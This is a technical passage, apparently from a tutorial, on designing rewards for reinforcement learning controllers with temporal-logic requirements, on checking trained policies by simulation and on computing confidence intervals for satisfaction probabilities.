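The most obvious denser reward is 1 for every step in the band. Under this reward, two thermostats in the first section had equal returns although one always failed. The worse policy can even have a higher return. Suppose that, over 100 steps, policy A leaves the band for exactly one step in every run, while policy B stays in the band throughout 95% of runs and outside it throughout the other 5%. A's return is 99 in every run and B's averages 95, so training would favour A, even though A satisfies the always property with probability 0 and B with probability 0.95.

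Ending each run at the first exit doesn't solve the problem, because a policy that always leaves at the last of the 100 steps still earns 99. A large enough penalty for leaving helps. With a penalty of M, that policy earns 99 − M and B earns 95 − 0.05M, so B ranks higher once M is above about 4.2. Guaranteeing the correct ranking for all pairs of policies takes a much larger penalty. The rewards for time in the band can differ by at most 100 between two policies, so a difference of δ in satisfaction probability determines the ranking if Mδ is greater than 100. If the probabilities differ by 0.01, M must be more than 10,000. The rewards for individual steps then have little effect, and the result is nearly the same as using the exact reward.

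A version of this reward also appears in work that sets out to maximise the satisfaction probability. Q-learning needs a sum of rewards over steps, whereas "always" takes a minimum over steps and "eventually" a maximum. Aksaray and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation,

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) · log(e^βx₁ + … + e^βxₙ),

which is never too small and is too large by at most (log n)/β. They then drop the logarithm and the factor 1/β, which leaves a sum that Q-learning can maximise. For an always property, each step earns −e^(−β) if the condition holds and −1 if it doesn't. They set β to 50, so a step in the band costs practically nothing and a step outside costs 1.

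For a plain G property, this is the same as the step-counting reward. Policy A loses 1 per run and policy B loses an average of 5, so A still has the higher average reward. The paper states that the policy found in this way has a satisfaction probability within about (log n)/β of the best possible, and here that bound is 0.09. If A and B are the only options, the true gap is 0.95. The error is in a proof step that treats maximising the average of a sum as equivalent to maximising the average of its logarithm, when the two problems can have different solutions. Venkataraman and colleagues use the same objective and state the same bound, so the evidence for both methods is their test runs, which went well on small grids.

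### Paying on arrival, with a discount

For an eventually property, a designer may pay the 1 as soon as the room enters the band, and most algorithms discount later rewards. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, point out that a run that first reaches its target at step k then earns γᵏ instead of 1. Suppose that a fast heater reaches the band at step 10 with probability 0.8, and a slow one reaches it at step 60 with probability 0.99. With γ = 0.99, their expected returns are

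fast: 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

slow: 0.99 × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.54

If the deadline is step 60, the slow heater is much more likely to meet it, but the fast one has the higher return.

When the horizon is finite, the designer can avoid this in two ways. One is to give the reward at the end of the horizon instead of on arrival. Every successful run then has the same return, γᵀ, so the ranking is correct, but the reward is even further from the actions that led to it. The other is to keep the reward on arrival and move γ closer to 1. With a deadline of T steps and a success probability of p, the expected return is between γᵀp and p. For T = 60 and γ = 0.99, γᵀ is 0.55, so a policy can rank below another whose success probability is little more than half as high. With γ = 0.9999, γᵀ is 0.994, and only policies with nearly equal success probabilities can be ranked in the wrong order.

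Without a deadline, no single value of γ is safe for every system, because arrival can take arbitrarily long. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 result that, in general, no translation of properties without a deadline into discounted rewards preserves the best policy or even a nearly best one. Their own algorithm, which uses no rewards, estimates the transition probabilities from simulation, computes a policy from them, and repeats this with ever stricter settings. With probability 1, it produces only optimal policies from some stage on, but which stage that is depends on the unknown system, so a user can't tell when the algorithm has reached it.

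The discount also matters for rewards based on an automaton. In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) presented what they describe as the first method to learn a policy for a linear temporal logic formula from experience, without a model of the environment. They run the formula's automaton alongside the environment and derive the reward from the automaton's acceptance condition, which specifies the automaton states that a satisfying run has to keep visiting. They claim that maximising the expected reward is equivalent to maximising the satisfaction probability. But they define the return with a discount factor below 1, and the example of the two heaters shows that the equivalence then needs a further condition. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) state more carefully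 that, with suitable rewards and a discount that depends on the automaton's state, the expected return approaches the satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, and only approximates it at any fixed γ.

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin also make the automaton reward denser. Their automaton moves by degrees instead of switching abruptly when a quantity crosses a threshold, so the reward changes smoothly with the actions. A simulator that can compute derivatives then gives the direction in which to change each action. They prove a bound on the difference between the smooth and abrupt returns, and the designer can tighten this bound by adjusting a parameter. In their experiments, the method achieved up to twice the return of methods with abrupt rewards. This comparison doesn't directly measure how many runs satisfied the formula.

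### Maximising the margin

The margin defined earlier is an attractive reward because it distinguishes a near miss from a bad failure, but maximizing its expected value can favor a policy that fails more often. For example, a policy with margin +1 in 90% of runs and −1 in the other 10% has an expected margin of 0.8, while a policy with margin +0.1 in every run never fails but has an expected margin of only 0.1.

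Capping the margin at 0.1 would fix this example, because the riskier policy would then average −0.01, but it would not fix every case. A policy that fails every run by 0.01 would average −0.01, which is higher than the −0.12 average of a policy that succeeds by 0.1 in 80% of runs and fails by 1 in the rest.

Margin rewards and discounting can therefore both lead training away from a policy that always satisfies the formula. Even if the slow heater reached the band with probability 1, its discounted return would be 0.55, still below the fast heater's 0.72. Counting steps is safer because a policy that stays in the band in every run earns the maximum possible return, and no policy that ever leaves can match it. The reversal between A and B matters when no perfect policy exists or when training stops before finding one, as is usual with a noisy environment and a neural network.

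The margin can still produce the better policy in practice. Aksaray and colleagues trained an agent to patrol two regions, first using their approximation of the satisfaction probability and then using that of the expected margin. After 2,000 episodes each, the policy trained for probability satisfied the formula in 73.2% of 500 runs, compared with 93.6% for the policy trained for the margin. They argue that the margin gives "partial credit" to runs that nearly succeed, whereas an algorithm with only the pass-or-fail score searches almost at random until it finds a success.

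The result is weaker evidence than the gap suggests. The paper reports one trained policy for each reward, so some of the difference could come from luck in training. It also says that the step size, which controls how far each update moves a Q value, shrank by 5% per episode. By episode 200 it was below 0.0001, so the remaining 1,800 episodes could change little. The experiment compares how quickly the agent learns from each reward early on, and doesn't show which reward would be better after long training.

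Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, train policies with a reward machine, an automaton that also outputs rewards. They avoid training on the expected margin because it may favour policies that do very well on a few runs but often violate the formula. Their machine has clocks to track time limits. When a run triggers a new obligation, such as returning to a region within one time unit, the machine splits its weight between that obligation and the rest of the formula. The reward at each step is proportional to the weight on branches that have not been violated.

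They prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. Lower returns are harder to interpret. A return of 0.5 is compatible with a satisfaction probability of 0, because when a run leaves the region and comes back too late, the branch for that deadline fails, but the rest of the formula can keep half of the weight and continue to produce reward.

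Their experiments used tasks such as moving a quantity above 3 and then below −3 while keeping it between −6 and 6. A harder version also required it to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit. They trained with five random seeds and tested on 100 episodes after every 5,000 training steps. They report higher satisfaction rates than earlier methods that use margins as rewards. They smoothed the published curves with a filter that takes the maximum over neighbouring tests, so the curves tend to lie above the measured rates.

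### Extra rewards that preserve the ranking

Potential-based shaping makes the exact reward denser without changing the order of any two policies. The designer assigns each enlarged state a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states closer to success. A step from s to s′ then earns an additional

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without a discount, these additions sum to the potential at the end of the run minus the potential at the start, because the potentials in between cancel. If the potential is 0 at the end of every run, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy when runs start in s₀.

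For the settling property, Φ could be the number of consecutive readings in the band divided by 51, which gives the controller reward early and takes it back if the run fails. In a cold room, Φ starts at 0. If the room enters the band and stays for 16 readings, the controller receives 16/51 over those readings, then loses 16/51 when the room leaves the band. A successful run has accumulated 1 by the time the count reaches 51. At the end of the run, the exact reward adds 1 and resetting Φ to 0 subtracts 1, so the total is still 1.

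If the potential doesn't return to 0 at the end, a run that finishes with 40 consecutive readings in the band keeps a reward of 40/51, or 0.78, even though it failed. A policy that always finishes this way would have the same average return as one that satisfies the formula in 39% of runs and finishes the others outside the band, because each success would give a return of 2 without the reset.

Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, derive their potentials from the structure of the automaton. They deal with formulas that a run can satisfy within a finite time, and expand the automaton to track the horizon too. One of their test problems is regulating a room's temperature. The classical convergence results for Q-learning are for finite state spaces, but temperature is continuous, so they treat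 the room as if it had finitely many states and bound the resulting error in the satisfaction probability. The bound depends on how quickly the transition probabilities change with the temperature. If the room's dynamics are unknown, the designer has to know a limit on this rate or estimate it from data. If the limit is estimated, the error bound is only as reliable as the estimate.

Other dense rewards have no such guarantee. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin warn that heuristic rewards can compromise the objective if designers are careless, and can slow learning by leading exploration in the wrong direction.

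### Splitting the task into stages

Meng and colleagues use a dense reward that doesn't preserve the ranking, and their results show how much it can help. A formula such as F[0,160] A lets the robot reach A at any step up to 160, which makes it hard to reward progress. Their method first picks a schedule of concrete times, for example reaching A at step 35 and B at step 120, and then trains one policy that takes the schedule as an input. The policy is rewarded for getting close to its current target, for completing each stage and for completing the whole task, and it is penalized for entering forbidden regions. At the last step, the reward also includes the margin of the whole run. At test time, the method uses a second network, which predicts the return, to choose the most promising schedule.

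They added the parts of the reward one at a time on the ten tasks with the moving point:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Margin only | 11.7% |
| with a penalty for forbidden regions | 46.9% |
| with the penalty and a bonus for each stage | 49.8% |
| with the penalty and a reward for closeness to the target | 84.6% |
| Full method | 89.0% |

The success rates are averages over seven random seeds. With the full method, the standard deviation between seeds was 9.6 percentage points, so the last improvement is small compared with the variation between training runs. The increase from 11.7% to 84.6% is far too large to be explained by that variation. On harder systems, the best version of the method reached 86.5% for a simulated quadrotor drone and 61.6% for a four-legged robot, while most of the other methods tested stayed below 10%.

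A reward based only on a single margin at the end of a run gives partial credit to the run as a whole but doesn't guide individual steps, so it can be nearly as hard to learn from as the exact reward. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) offers another way to guide each step, using a reward based on a tube (a region of allowed values that changes over time).

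### Putting the property in a constraint

A designer usually has other aims, such as low energy use. The designer can maximise the ordinary return subject to p ≥ θ instead of combining all the aims in one reward. This requirement can be written as a standard limit on the expected total cost of a run, with a cost of 1 if the run violates the formula and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then 1 − p, so limiting it to 1 − θ is equivalent to requiring p ≥ θ. With other costs, such a limit doesn't generally impose the requirement, as the first section showed.

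A common way to train under a constraint is to maximise

E[J] + λ(p − θ),

raising the weight λ while too few runs satisfy the formula and lowering it when more than enough do. Voloshin and colleagues likewise keep the formula as a constraint, apart from the cost that the policy should minimise. The approach makes the required probability explicit, which no choice of weights in a mixed reward does. It doesn't make the cost any less sparse, and the algorithm has to estimate p from the runs it has. If θ is 0.95 and the algorithm uses 100 runs per update, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.02.

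When more reliability requires more energy, the best policy that meets the constraint satisfies the property with probability exactly θ. Even a slight shortfall in training then leaves the controller below the requirement, so a designer who needs a probability of 0.95 is better off training for a higher value.

### Why the property needs its own check

Dense rewards are often the only practical way to obtain a controller that satisfies the formula, but the ranking reversals are a reason not to judge the finished controller by them. A designer can train several candidate policies with a margin or a staged reward, then score new runs of each with the formula itself.

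A controller with a high return still has to be checked by simulation, even when the training method has a proven link between return and the probability of satisfying the property. The proofs typically concern the best policy, or a limit such as γ approaching 1, while real training stops after a fixed number of steps and may produce a policy far from the best.

Success rates in papers on training aren't always satisfaction probabilities either. Meng and colleagues gave their own method one attempt from each starting state, but gave each competing method ten and kept the attempt with the highest margin. This makes their method's lead more convincing, but the competitors' success rates can be far above their satisfaction probabilities, because a policy that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in ten with probability 0.97. The rates are also averages over several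 tasks, and a method can average 89% even if it always fails on one task in ten.

Even a correctly measured satisfaction probability has limited meaning, because a run can satisfy a formula without testing all of it. For example, if a thermostat always keeps the room within the band, every run satisfies the requirement that the room return to the band within ten steps whenever it leaves, but the runs provide no evidence about how the thermostat would recover. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) examines this problem for policies trained with temporal logic, including which clauses of a formula were relevant to what the policy learned. In its example on a small grid world, two equally successful paths differ in whether one of the clauses played any part. To assess recovery, a tester therefore has to include runs that start outside the band and report their satisfaction probability separately.

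## Running the simulation check on a trained policy

The share of simulated runs that pass estimates a controller's satisfaction probability only if every run comes from the same policy and environment and whether the tester counts a run does not depend on its outcome. Most of the work in a simulation check goes into meeting these two conditions.

### Fixing the policy, the start and the disturbances

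The tester starts with a saved copy of the network and switches off all learning. Freezing the weights isn't always enough, because many training programs rescale each observation using a running average of past ones. If that average keeps changing during the test, so does the policy. Before each run, the tester also has to clear any internal memory and restart any clock or counters the policy has.

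Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *PyDSMC*, compared training curves with separate test runs made repeatedly during training, without exploration. Most of the training curves lay outside the test runs' confidence intervals. On two benchmark tasks, the training curve also peaked at a different time from the policy's measured performance, so a network saved at the curve's peak would have been far from the best. The training curve was a good guide to performance in a few cases, but the researchers had to search for them.

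The test should choose actions the same way the deployed controller will, either by sampling from the policy's probabilities or by always taking the most probable action. Suppose that, at the edge of the band, the thermostat's network gives the strong correction a probability of 0.51, and that the room leaves the band with probability 0.01 after either correction. If actions are sampled, the room stays in the band for 50 steps with probability 0.948, as before. If the thermostat always picks the strong correction, the probability rises to 0.953. For another controller, the difference could be much larger, or the probability could fall instead.

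If there is no randomness in the actions, the simulator or the starting state, every run is the same, and a thousand runs provide no more information than one. *ROVER* (2025), a paper on checking robot policies against temporal-logic rules, tested a driving policy for the video game Mario Kart on 100 runs with the goal and surroundings fixed. The runs differed only because the policy chose its actions at random, so they are evidence of how consistently it drives in that situation, but not of how it would drive in others.

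A simulation check needs a stated distribution of starting states because the satisfaction probability is an average over them. The thermostat stays in the band for 50 steps with probability 0.948 from the centre and 0.937 from the edge. If half the runs start at the centre and half at the edge, the average is 0.942. If one run in ten starts cold and the rest start at the centre, it is 0.853, because every cold start fails.

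Disturbances such as draughts, sensor noise and delays need a stated distribution as well. If draughts vary from home to home, the simulation should draw a new one for each run. Using the same draught for all thousand runs gives the probability for only one home. When the policy receives noisy readings, the program that evaluates the formula should still use the simulator's true temperature, unless the requirement is about the readings.

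### From the first step to the verdict

For the always property G[0,T] band, the test looks like this:

```
freeze the weights and input scaling; choose the action setting
passes = 0
for run = 1 to n:
    start a new stream of random numbers
    x = random starting temperature
    clear the policy's memory
    margin = +infinity
    for t = 0 to T:
        margin = min(margin, x - 19, 22 - x)
        if margin < 0:    verdict = FAIL; leave the inner loop
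        if t = T:         verdict = PASS; leave the inner loop
        a = the policy's action for x
        if a is invalid:  verdict = FAIL; leave the inner loop
        x = the simulator's next temperature after action a
    record the verdict, its cause, the margin, t and the seed
    if verdict = PASS: passes = passes + 1
estimate = passes / n
```

For F[0,T] band, the margin starts at minus infinity, and at each step the program keeps the larger of the old margin and the current distance to the nearer limit. The run passes as soon as its margin reaches 0, and fails if the margin is still negative at step T.

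With a cold start and a ten-step deadline, stopping at the first entry shortens the average run from 10 steps to 4.5. Early stopping saves little for an always property under a good controller, because most runs go the full length. The thermostat's 50-step runs shorten to an average of 48.7 steps.

Stopping a run early can change the margin, though not the verdict. The margin at the first exit can be too high, because a room temperature that is 0.1 degrees outside the band may later be 3 degrees outside it. The margin at the first entry can be too low, because the temperature may move further into the band. A tester who wants the full margin has to continue every run to the horizon.

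Simulators often limit the length of a run, and the limit may be shorter than the formula needs. *RLRom* (Gómez-Ruiz, Donzé and Dang) gives the example of a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, with a formula of the form F[0,400] G[0,100] pole-up. Determining whether a run satisfies this formula can take 500 steps. The current version of the standard cart-pole simulator allows exactly 500, but an older version stopped at 200.

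The tester needs to choose a rule for counting undecided runs before seeing the results. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested network policies for 600 steps in 512 parallel copies of each environment and counted truncated runs as failures. A rule like this can only make a controller look worse than it is. If the property is about a bad event, such as a crash, the cautious rule is to count an undecided run as a crash.

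A network may also choose an action that isn't available in the current state, such as turning on a heater that a safety switch has locked. Some programs substitute the network's next-highest-ranked action, which is a fair test only if the deployed software does the same. A program can instead move the run to a "stalled" state that it never leaves. A stalled run fails to reach its goal, but it also never crashes, so a controller that often stalls can have a misleadingly low crash probability.

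### Ways to spoil the count

A simulator's seed determines its whole sequence of random numbers, so starting every run from the same seed repeats the disturbances. If the policy is deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the whole run repeats. This mistake is easier to overlook when eight parallel workers share one seed. A thousand runs then contain only 125 different ones, each counted eight times. The estimate is still right on average, but for the thermostat its standard error is 0.020 instead of 0.007, and a confidence interval calculated for a thousand independent runs will be much too narrow.

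Running two controllers on the same seeds often reduces the effect of luck on the comparison, because both face the same draughts and sensor noise. Each controller's runs are still independent of one another. A tester can also score several formulas on the same runs. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, point out that the resulting intervals are not independent, which matters when claiming that all of them are correct at once.

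Automatic resets can hide failures. Many parallel simulators start a new run as soon as one ends, and return the first observation of the new run in place of the last observation of the old one. Suppose the simulator ends a run because the temperature has left the band at step 30. The testing program then receives the new run's starting temperature of 20.5 degrees, which is inside the band, so it never records the exit and may count the old run as a pass. Such simulators usually provide the true last observation separately, and the program has to use it.

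Giving each worker a fixed number of steps instead of a fixed number of runs also biases the estimate. Suppose each worker simulates the thermostat for 60 steps, starting a new 50-step run from the centre whenever one ends, and the tester counts only the runs that finish. After a pass at step 50, the next run has only ten steps left, so it can finish only by failing. The share of passes is then about 0.938 instead of 0.948, and adding more workers doesn't remove the bias. Counting the unfinished runs as failures lowers the share much further, to about 0.47.

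Taking the first thousand results to arrive from a pool of workers also favours short runs, which are mostly failures for an always property and mostly passes for an eventually property. Deciding in advance which runs count, for example the first 20 that each worker starts, and finishing all of them avoids this bias.

Sometimes the simulator crashes. If 1,000 runs produce 930 passes, 30 failures and 40 crashes, leaving out the crashes gives a pass rate of 930/960, or 0.969. This may be too high, because simulators often crash at extreme values, which are more likely when the controller is failing. The pass rate would be 0.93 if all 40 crashed runs would have failed, and 0.97 if all would have passed. The tester should report this range or count the crashes as failures. Repeating a crashed run from its recorded seed may also reveal the cause.

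A system with a known answer is a good test of the whole program. For the thermostat starting at the centre, the share of passes in 10,000 runs should be within about 0.004 of the known answer, 0.9476, in 19 tests out of 20. *Finite-State Controllers* includes a similar check, in which the simulated values for small controllers extracted from the trained networks were close to the values from formal verification.

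### The Racetrack experiments

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020) used Racetrack, a driving game originally played with pencil and paper. A car has to cross a grid from a start line to a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the controller can change the car's velocity by at most one unit along each axis, which gives nine possible actions. Each action fails with probability 0.2, leaving the velocity unchanged, to imitate a slippery road.

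They trained the networks by deep Q-learning, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 20 to 50 for crashing, and a discount factor of 0.99. With larger penalties, the car learned to stand still or drive in circles. With smaller ones, it learned to crash quickly. They chose the reward because it made training work, and tested the finished networks with two formulas instead:

F crashed

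¬crashed U goal

The first means that the car eventually crashes, and the second means that it reaches the goal without crashing first. A car that stands still never crashes, so a low crash probability alone doesn't show that the car can drive.

Neither formula has a time limit, but each run was capped at 10,000 steps, so in practice both were finite-horizon properties with a horizon far longer than a normal drive. The probability of the always property "on the track at every step" is 1 minus the crash probability.

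The researchers tested the policy from every cell of the track, starting with the car at rest, and coloured each cell of the map by the result. For each cell, they used enough runs to keep the error within 0.01 with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to each cell separately, so on a track with 400 cells, we could expect up to 20 estimates to have errors larger than 0.01.

On one of the three maps, the networks with the highest training returns were fairly safe, with crash probabilities mostly below 0.1. On the other two, the crash probability was above 0.5 over large parts of the track. The researchers then simulated a more slippery road on one of these maps by raising the chance of a failed action from 0.2 to 0.5, without retraining. They used exhaustive model checking to calculate the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve in these conditions. The network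 came close to that probability only near the goal line. A tester needs this comparison to tell how many failures were unavoidable, since even the best policy sometimes failed. How much a poor result matters for deployment depends on whether real roads are ever that slippery.

More training could also make a policy worse in some parts of a map. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes on the same map, the average return rose slightly and the probability of reaching the goal improved overall, but in an area near the start that probability fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped map, a network whose training episodes all began at the start line found a route around the bottom first and never learned to drive the top. The training curves did not show either problem.

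The number of runs needed depended mainly on the quality of the policy. Barely trained networks nearly always crashed and well-trained ones nearly always reached the goal, so relatively few runs were enough for both. Half-trained networks needed the most. If a run passes with probability p, its pass-or-fail score has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95. Estimating p to the same precision therefore takes about five times as many runs at 0.5 as at 0.95.

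To test how the method scales, the researchers divided each cell of one map into smaller and smaller squares, until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell hardly grew. This should hold for other simulators too, because the estimate's precision depends on the number of runs and the value of p, not on the number of states. The computing time per starting cell grew in proportion to the size of the map, since each drive took more steps. The experiments still took more than 158,000 processing hours, largely because they covered every cell for many networks.

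These networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units each, and a call took at most 4 milliseconds. A large network that processes camera images would make each run slower.

The *Deep Statistical Model Checking* researchers later ran the same test at intervals during training and focused further training on the weakest areas, reporting significant improvements. Test runs used this way become part of the training, so the finished policy needs new test runs.

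### Tools for testing policies

*COOL-MC* (2022) connects trained policies to Storm, an exhaustive model checker that calls the policy while building the Markov chain. This approach requires a formal model of the environment. MoGym, a toolbox based on the Racetrack method, uses simulation instead. Gros and colleagues point out that MoGym also needs a formal model, whereas most benchmark tasks in reinforcement learning are ordinary programs that follow Gymnasium, a standard interface between a policy and its environment.

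Their tool, PyDSMC, works with any environment that has this interface. It has built-in properties, such as reaching a goal, and users can define others, including a finite-horizon always property. It can stop after a set number of runs, after a set time, or when the confidence interval is narrow enough. It offers sound intervals as well as the more common approximate ones.

By default, PyDSMC aims for a relative error of 5% with 95% confidence, which is coarse for a good controller. For example, an interval from 0.901 to 0.995 for the probability of success meets this default, but the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to almost 10%. A tester mainly interested in failures should set a smaller error or have the tool estimate the failure probability directly.

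*RLRom* adds a monitor to a Gymnasium environment and updates the margin of a signal temporal logic formula after every step. It can run many episodes with different seeds, but Gómez-Ruiz and colleagues do not describe confidence intervals, so users would have to calculate them from the results.

D'Argenio and colleagues note that many general-purpose statistical model checkers default to choosing actions uniformly at random when the model leaves choices open. A tester who forgets to connect the trained policy may therefore get a result for random actions, with no error message. In Racetrack, the mistake would be easy to notice because random driving reaches the goal with probability below 0.1 except right at the goal line. On an easier task, random actions might succeed often enough for the result to look plausible.

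There are still fewer methods for verifying whole runs than for verifying single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists only three whole-run methods in its main tool comparison and reports that verification over many steps has no standard benchmarks. Published satisfaction rates are therefore hard to compare, since they may come from different simulators, starting states and rules for unfinished runs.

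### A learned throttle controller

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested a learned throttle controller for a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft. Each run lasts 60 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. The simulator calculates the airspeed and engine power and holds the rest of the aircraft's motion constant. The requirement is an always property for the end of the run:

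G[T−W,T] ( |V − V*| / V* ≤ τ )

The airspeed V must stay within a fraction τ of its target V* for the last W seconds of the run, regardless of what happens earlier. In the easiest scenario, τ is 5%, W is 10 seconds and V* is 500 feet per second, so the airspeed must stay between 475 and 525 feet per second for the last 10 seconds.

They trained one policy, using a reward for accurate tracking and smooth throttle changes, and tested it in three forms. The first was the policy alone. The second added a filter that limits how quickly the throttle can change. The third added a "conformal shield", which predicts the airspeed a few steps ahead and allows for errors as large as those seen in earlier predictions. The shield then picks a throttle setting that keeps the worst-case margin positive, if there is one. Each form had 20 independent runs in each of four scenarios. Converted from percentages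 to numbers of runs, the results were:

| Scenario | τ and W | Passes, policy alone | Passes with filter | Passes with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5%, 10 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mild | 4%, 8 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate | 3%, 6 s | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Strong | 2%, 5 s | 12 | 15 | 19 |

The paper gives no confidence intervals, and 20 runs leave a lot of uncertainty. A controller that fails one run in ten would pass all 20 with probability 0.12. In the strong scenario, the shield seems to improve on the policy alone, with 19 passes against 12. If both had the same pass probability, Fisher's exact test gives about a 2% chance of a gap at least this large. The chance is about 18% for the gap between the shield and the filter, so there is little evidence that the shield works better than the much simpler filter.

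The scenarios add disturbances and tighten the formula at the same time. A run that ends 3% away from the target speed passes in the nominal scenario and fails in the strong one. The fall from 20 passes to 12 therefore doesn't measure the effect of the disturbances alone. Scoring the recorded runs of every scenario with the same formula would separate the two effects.

One of the average margins the paper reports is incompatible with the number of passes. In the strong scenario, a run exactly on target has a margin of 0.02, and no run can have a higher one. The policy with the filter passed 15 runs and failed 5, so its average margin must be below 0.015, but the paper gives 0.017. The margin and verdict of each run would show which figure is wrong.

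The 19 passes in 20 runs are the evidence for the probability that a whole run satisfies the formula in the strong scenario. Beirami and Islam conclude that the shield provides a strong probabilistic safety guarantee, but the shield's allowance for prediction errors puts no lower limit on this probability. They set the allowance to cover the next airspeed with a probability of only 0.7, and calibrated it on runs in nominal conditions.

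## Confidence intervals from a fixed number of runs

The throttle controller with the shield passed 19 of 20 runs in its hardest scenario. The thermostat might pass 948 of 1,000 runs. Both pass rates are about 0.95, but the thermostat's is much better evidence, because one run changes the rate by 0.05 in a set of 20 and by only 0.001 in a set of 1,000. A confidence interval is a range for the satisfaction probability p, calculated from the number of runs and passes. The Clopper–Pearson method, explained below, gives a range of 0.751 to 0.999 for the throttle controller and 0.932 to 0.961 for the thermostat.

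### What the confidence level promises

The confidence level, usually 95%, describes the rule that produces the interval. If a tester repeated the test many times, with 1,000 new runs each time, the interval would vary slightly while p stayed the same. The coverage is the share of these intervals that contain p, and a rule with 95% coverage misses p in one test out of 20.

Coverage can depend on p, which the tester doesn't know. Budde and colleagues therefore call a method sound only if its coverage is at least the stated confidence level for every possible p. A method whose coverage averages 95% over all p but is lower for some p isn't sound at the 95% level.

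Once the thermostat's interval has been computed as 0.932 to 0.961, p is either in it or not, and the 95% is not the probability that it is. To give that probability, the tester would need a prior, which is a probability distribution for p from before the test. The result would then be a "credible interval" rather than a confidence interval. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) leave credible intervals out of *What Are the Odds?*, their survey of interval methods for model checking, because they see no way to justify a prior for systems in general.

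The pass rate of a second set of 1,000 runs would vary by chance too, so it would fall within the first interval only about 83% of the time. The interval also doesn't guarantee that any single run will pass, since each run of the thermostat still fails with a probability of about 5%.

### Four rules for turning passes into an interval

Suppose k of n runs pass, so p̂ = k/n. Let δ be 1 minus the confidence level, and let z be the matching multiplier from the normal distribution. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and z is 1.96.

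The Wald interval is the one in most textbooks. For large n, the pass rate p̂ has approximately a normal distribution around p, with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). The Wald interval uses p̂ in place of the unknown p:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This substitution makes the interval unreliable for controllers that rarely fail. If a test happens to produce too few failures, p̂ is too high and the estimated standard deviation is too small, so the interval is centered too high and is too narrow. If every run passes, the interval shrinks to the single point 1. For 19 passes in 20 runs, its upper end is 1.046, which isn't a valid probability.

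The Wilson interval keeps the unknown p in the standard deviation. It contains every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval always stays between 0 and 1, and it has a positive width even if every run passes. But it relies on the normal approximation, which is poor when few failures are likely. Suppose a controller fails in 17 of every 100,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs has no failures with probability 0.84, and the interval then contains the true failure probability, 0.00017. With one failure, the interval starts at about 0.00018, just above the true value, and with more failures it starts higher. The coverage is therefore 0.84 instead of 0.95, although in this case all the intervals that miss the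 true value overstate the risk.

Some programs widen the Wilson interval with a "continuity correction" to account for the number of passes being a whole number. Meggendorfer and two colleagues stated as a theorem that the corrected interval always reaches its confidence level. Their later paper with Budde and Hartmanns lists it as unsound, because its coverage falls below the confidence level when that level is high and p is close to 0 or 1. For example, with 1,000 runs, a confidence level of 99% and a failure probability of 3 in 100,000, its coverage is 97%.

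The Okamoto bound, from 1959, avoids the normal approximation. It holds for every n and p:

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The proof looks at the random number e^(sn(p̂ − p)) for some positive s. If p̂ exceeds p by ε or more, this number is at least e^(snε). A positive random number reaches a value v with a probability of at most its average divided by v, and the average here is at most e^(ns²/8) because the runs are independent. Choosing s = 4ε gives the bound. The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so allowing each a probability of δ/2 gives the interval

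p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ)/2n).

The interval is sound but wider than necessary, because its width depends only on n and δ, even though pass rates vary much less from test to test when p is near 1 than when it is near 0.5. Many authors call it the Hoeffding bound, after a more general inequality from 1963.

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval uses the exact distribution of the number of passes. Its lower end is the value of p at which k or more passes would have probability δ/2, and its upper end is the value at which k or fewer passes would have probability δ/2. For 948 passes in 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the interval is 0.9324 to 0.9609. A controller with p = 0.9324 would pass 948 or more runs in 2.5% of such tests, and one with p = 0.9609 would pass 948 or fewer in 2.5% of them.

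This rule is sound for any true value p. The interval lies entirely above p only if the test produced so many passes that, at this p, a count at least that high has probability below δ/2. Let k* be the smallest such count. The interval is too high exactly when the test produces at least k* passes, which happens with probability below δ/2. The same argument applies to intervals that are too low, so the total probability of an error is below δ. It is usually well below δ because the number of passes is a whole number, so the tail probabilities change in steps and usually skip over δ/2.

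The ends are quantiles of the beta distribution, which statistical software and spreadsheets can compute:

lower end = B(δ/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper end = B(1 − δ/2; k + 1, n − k)

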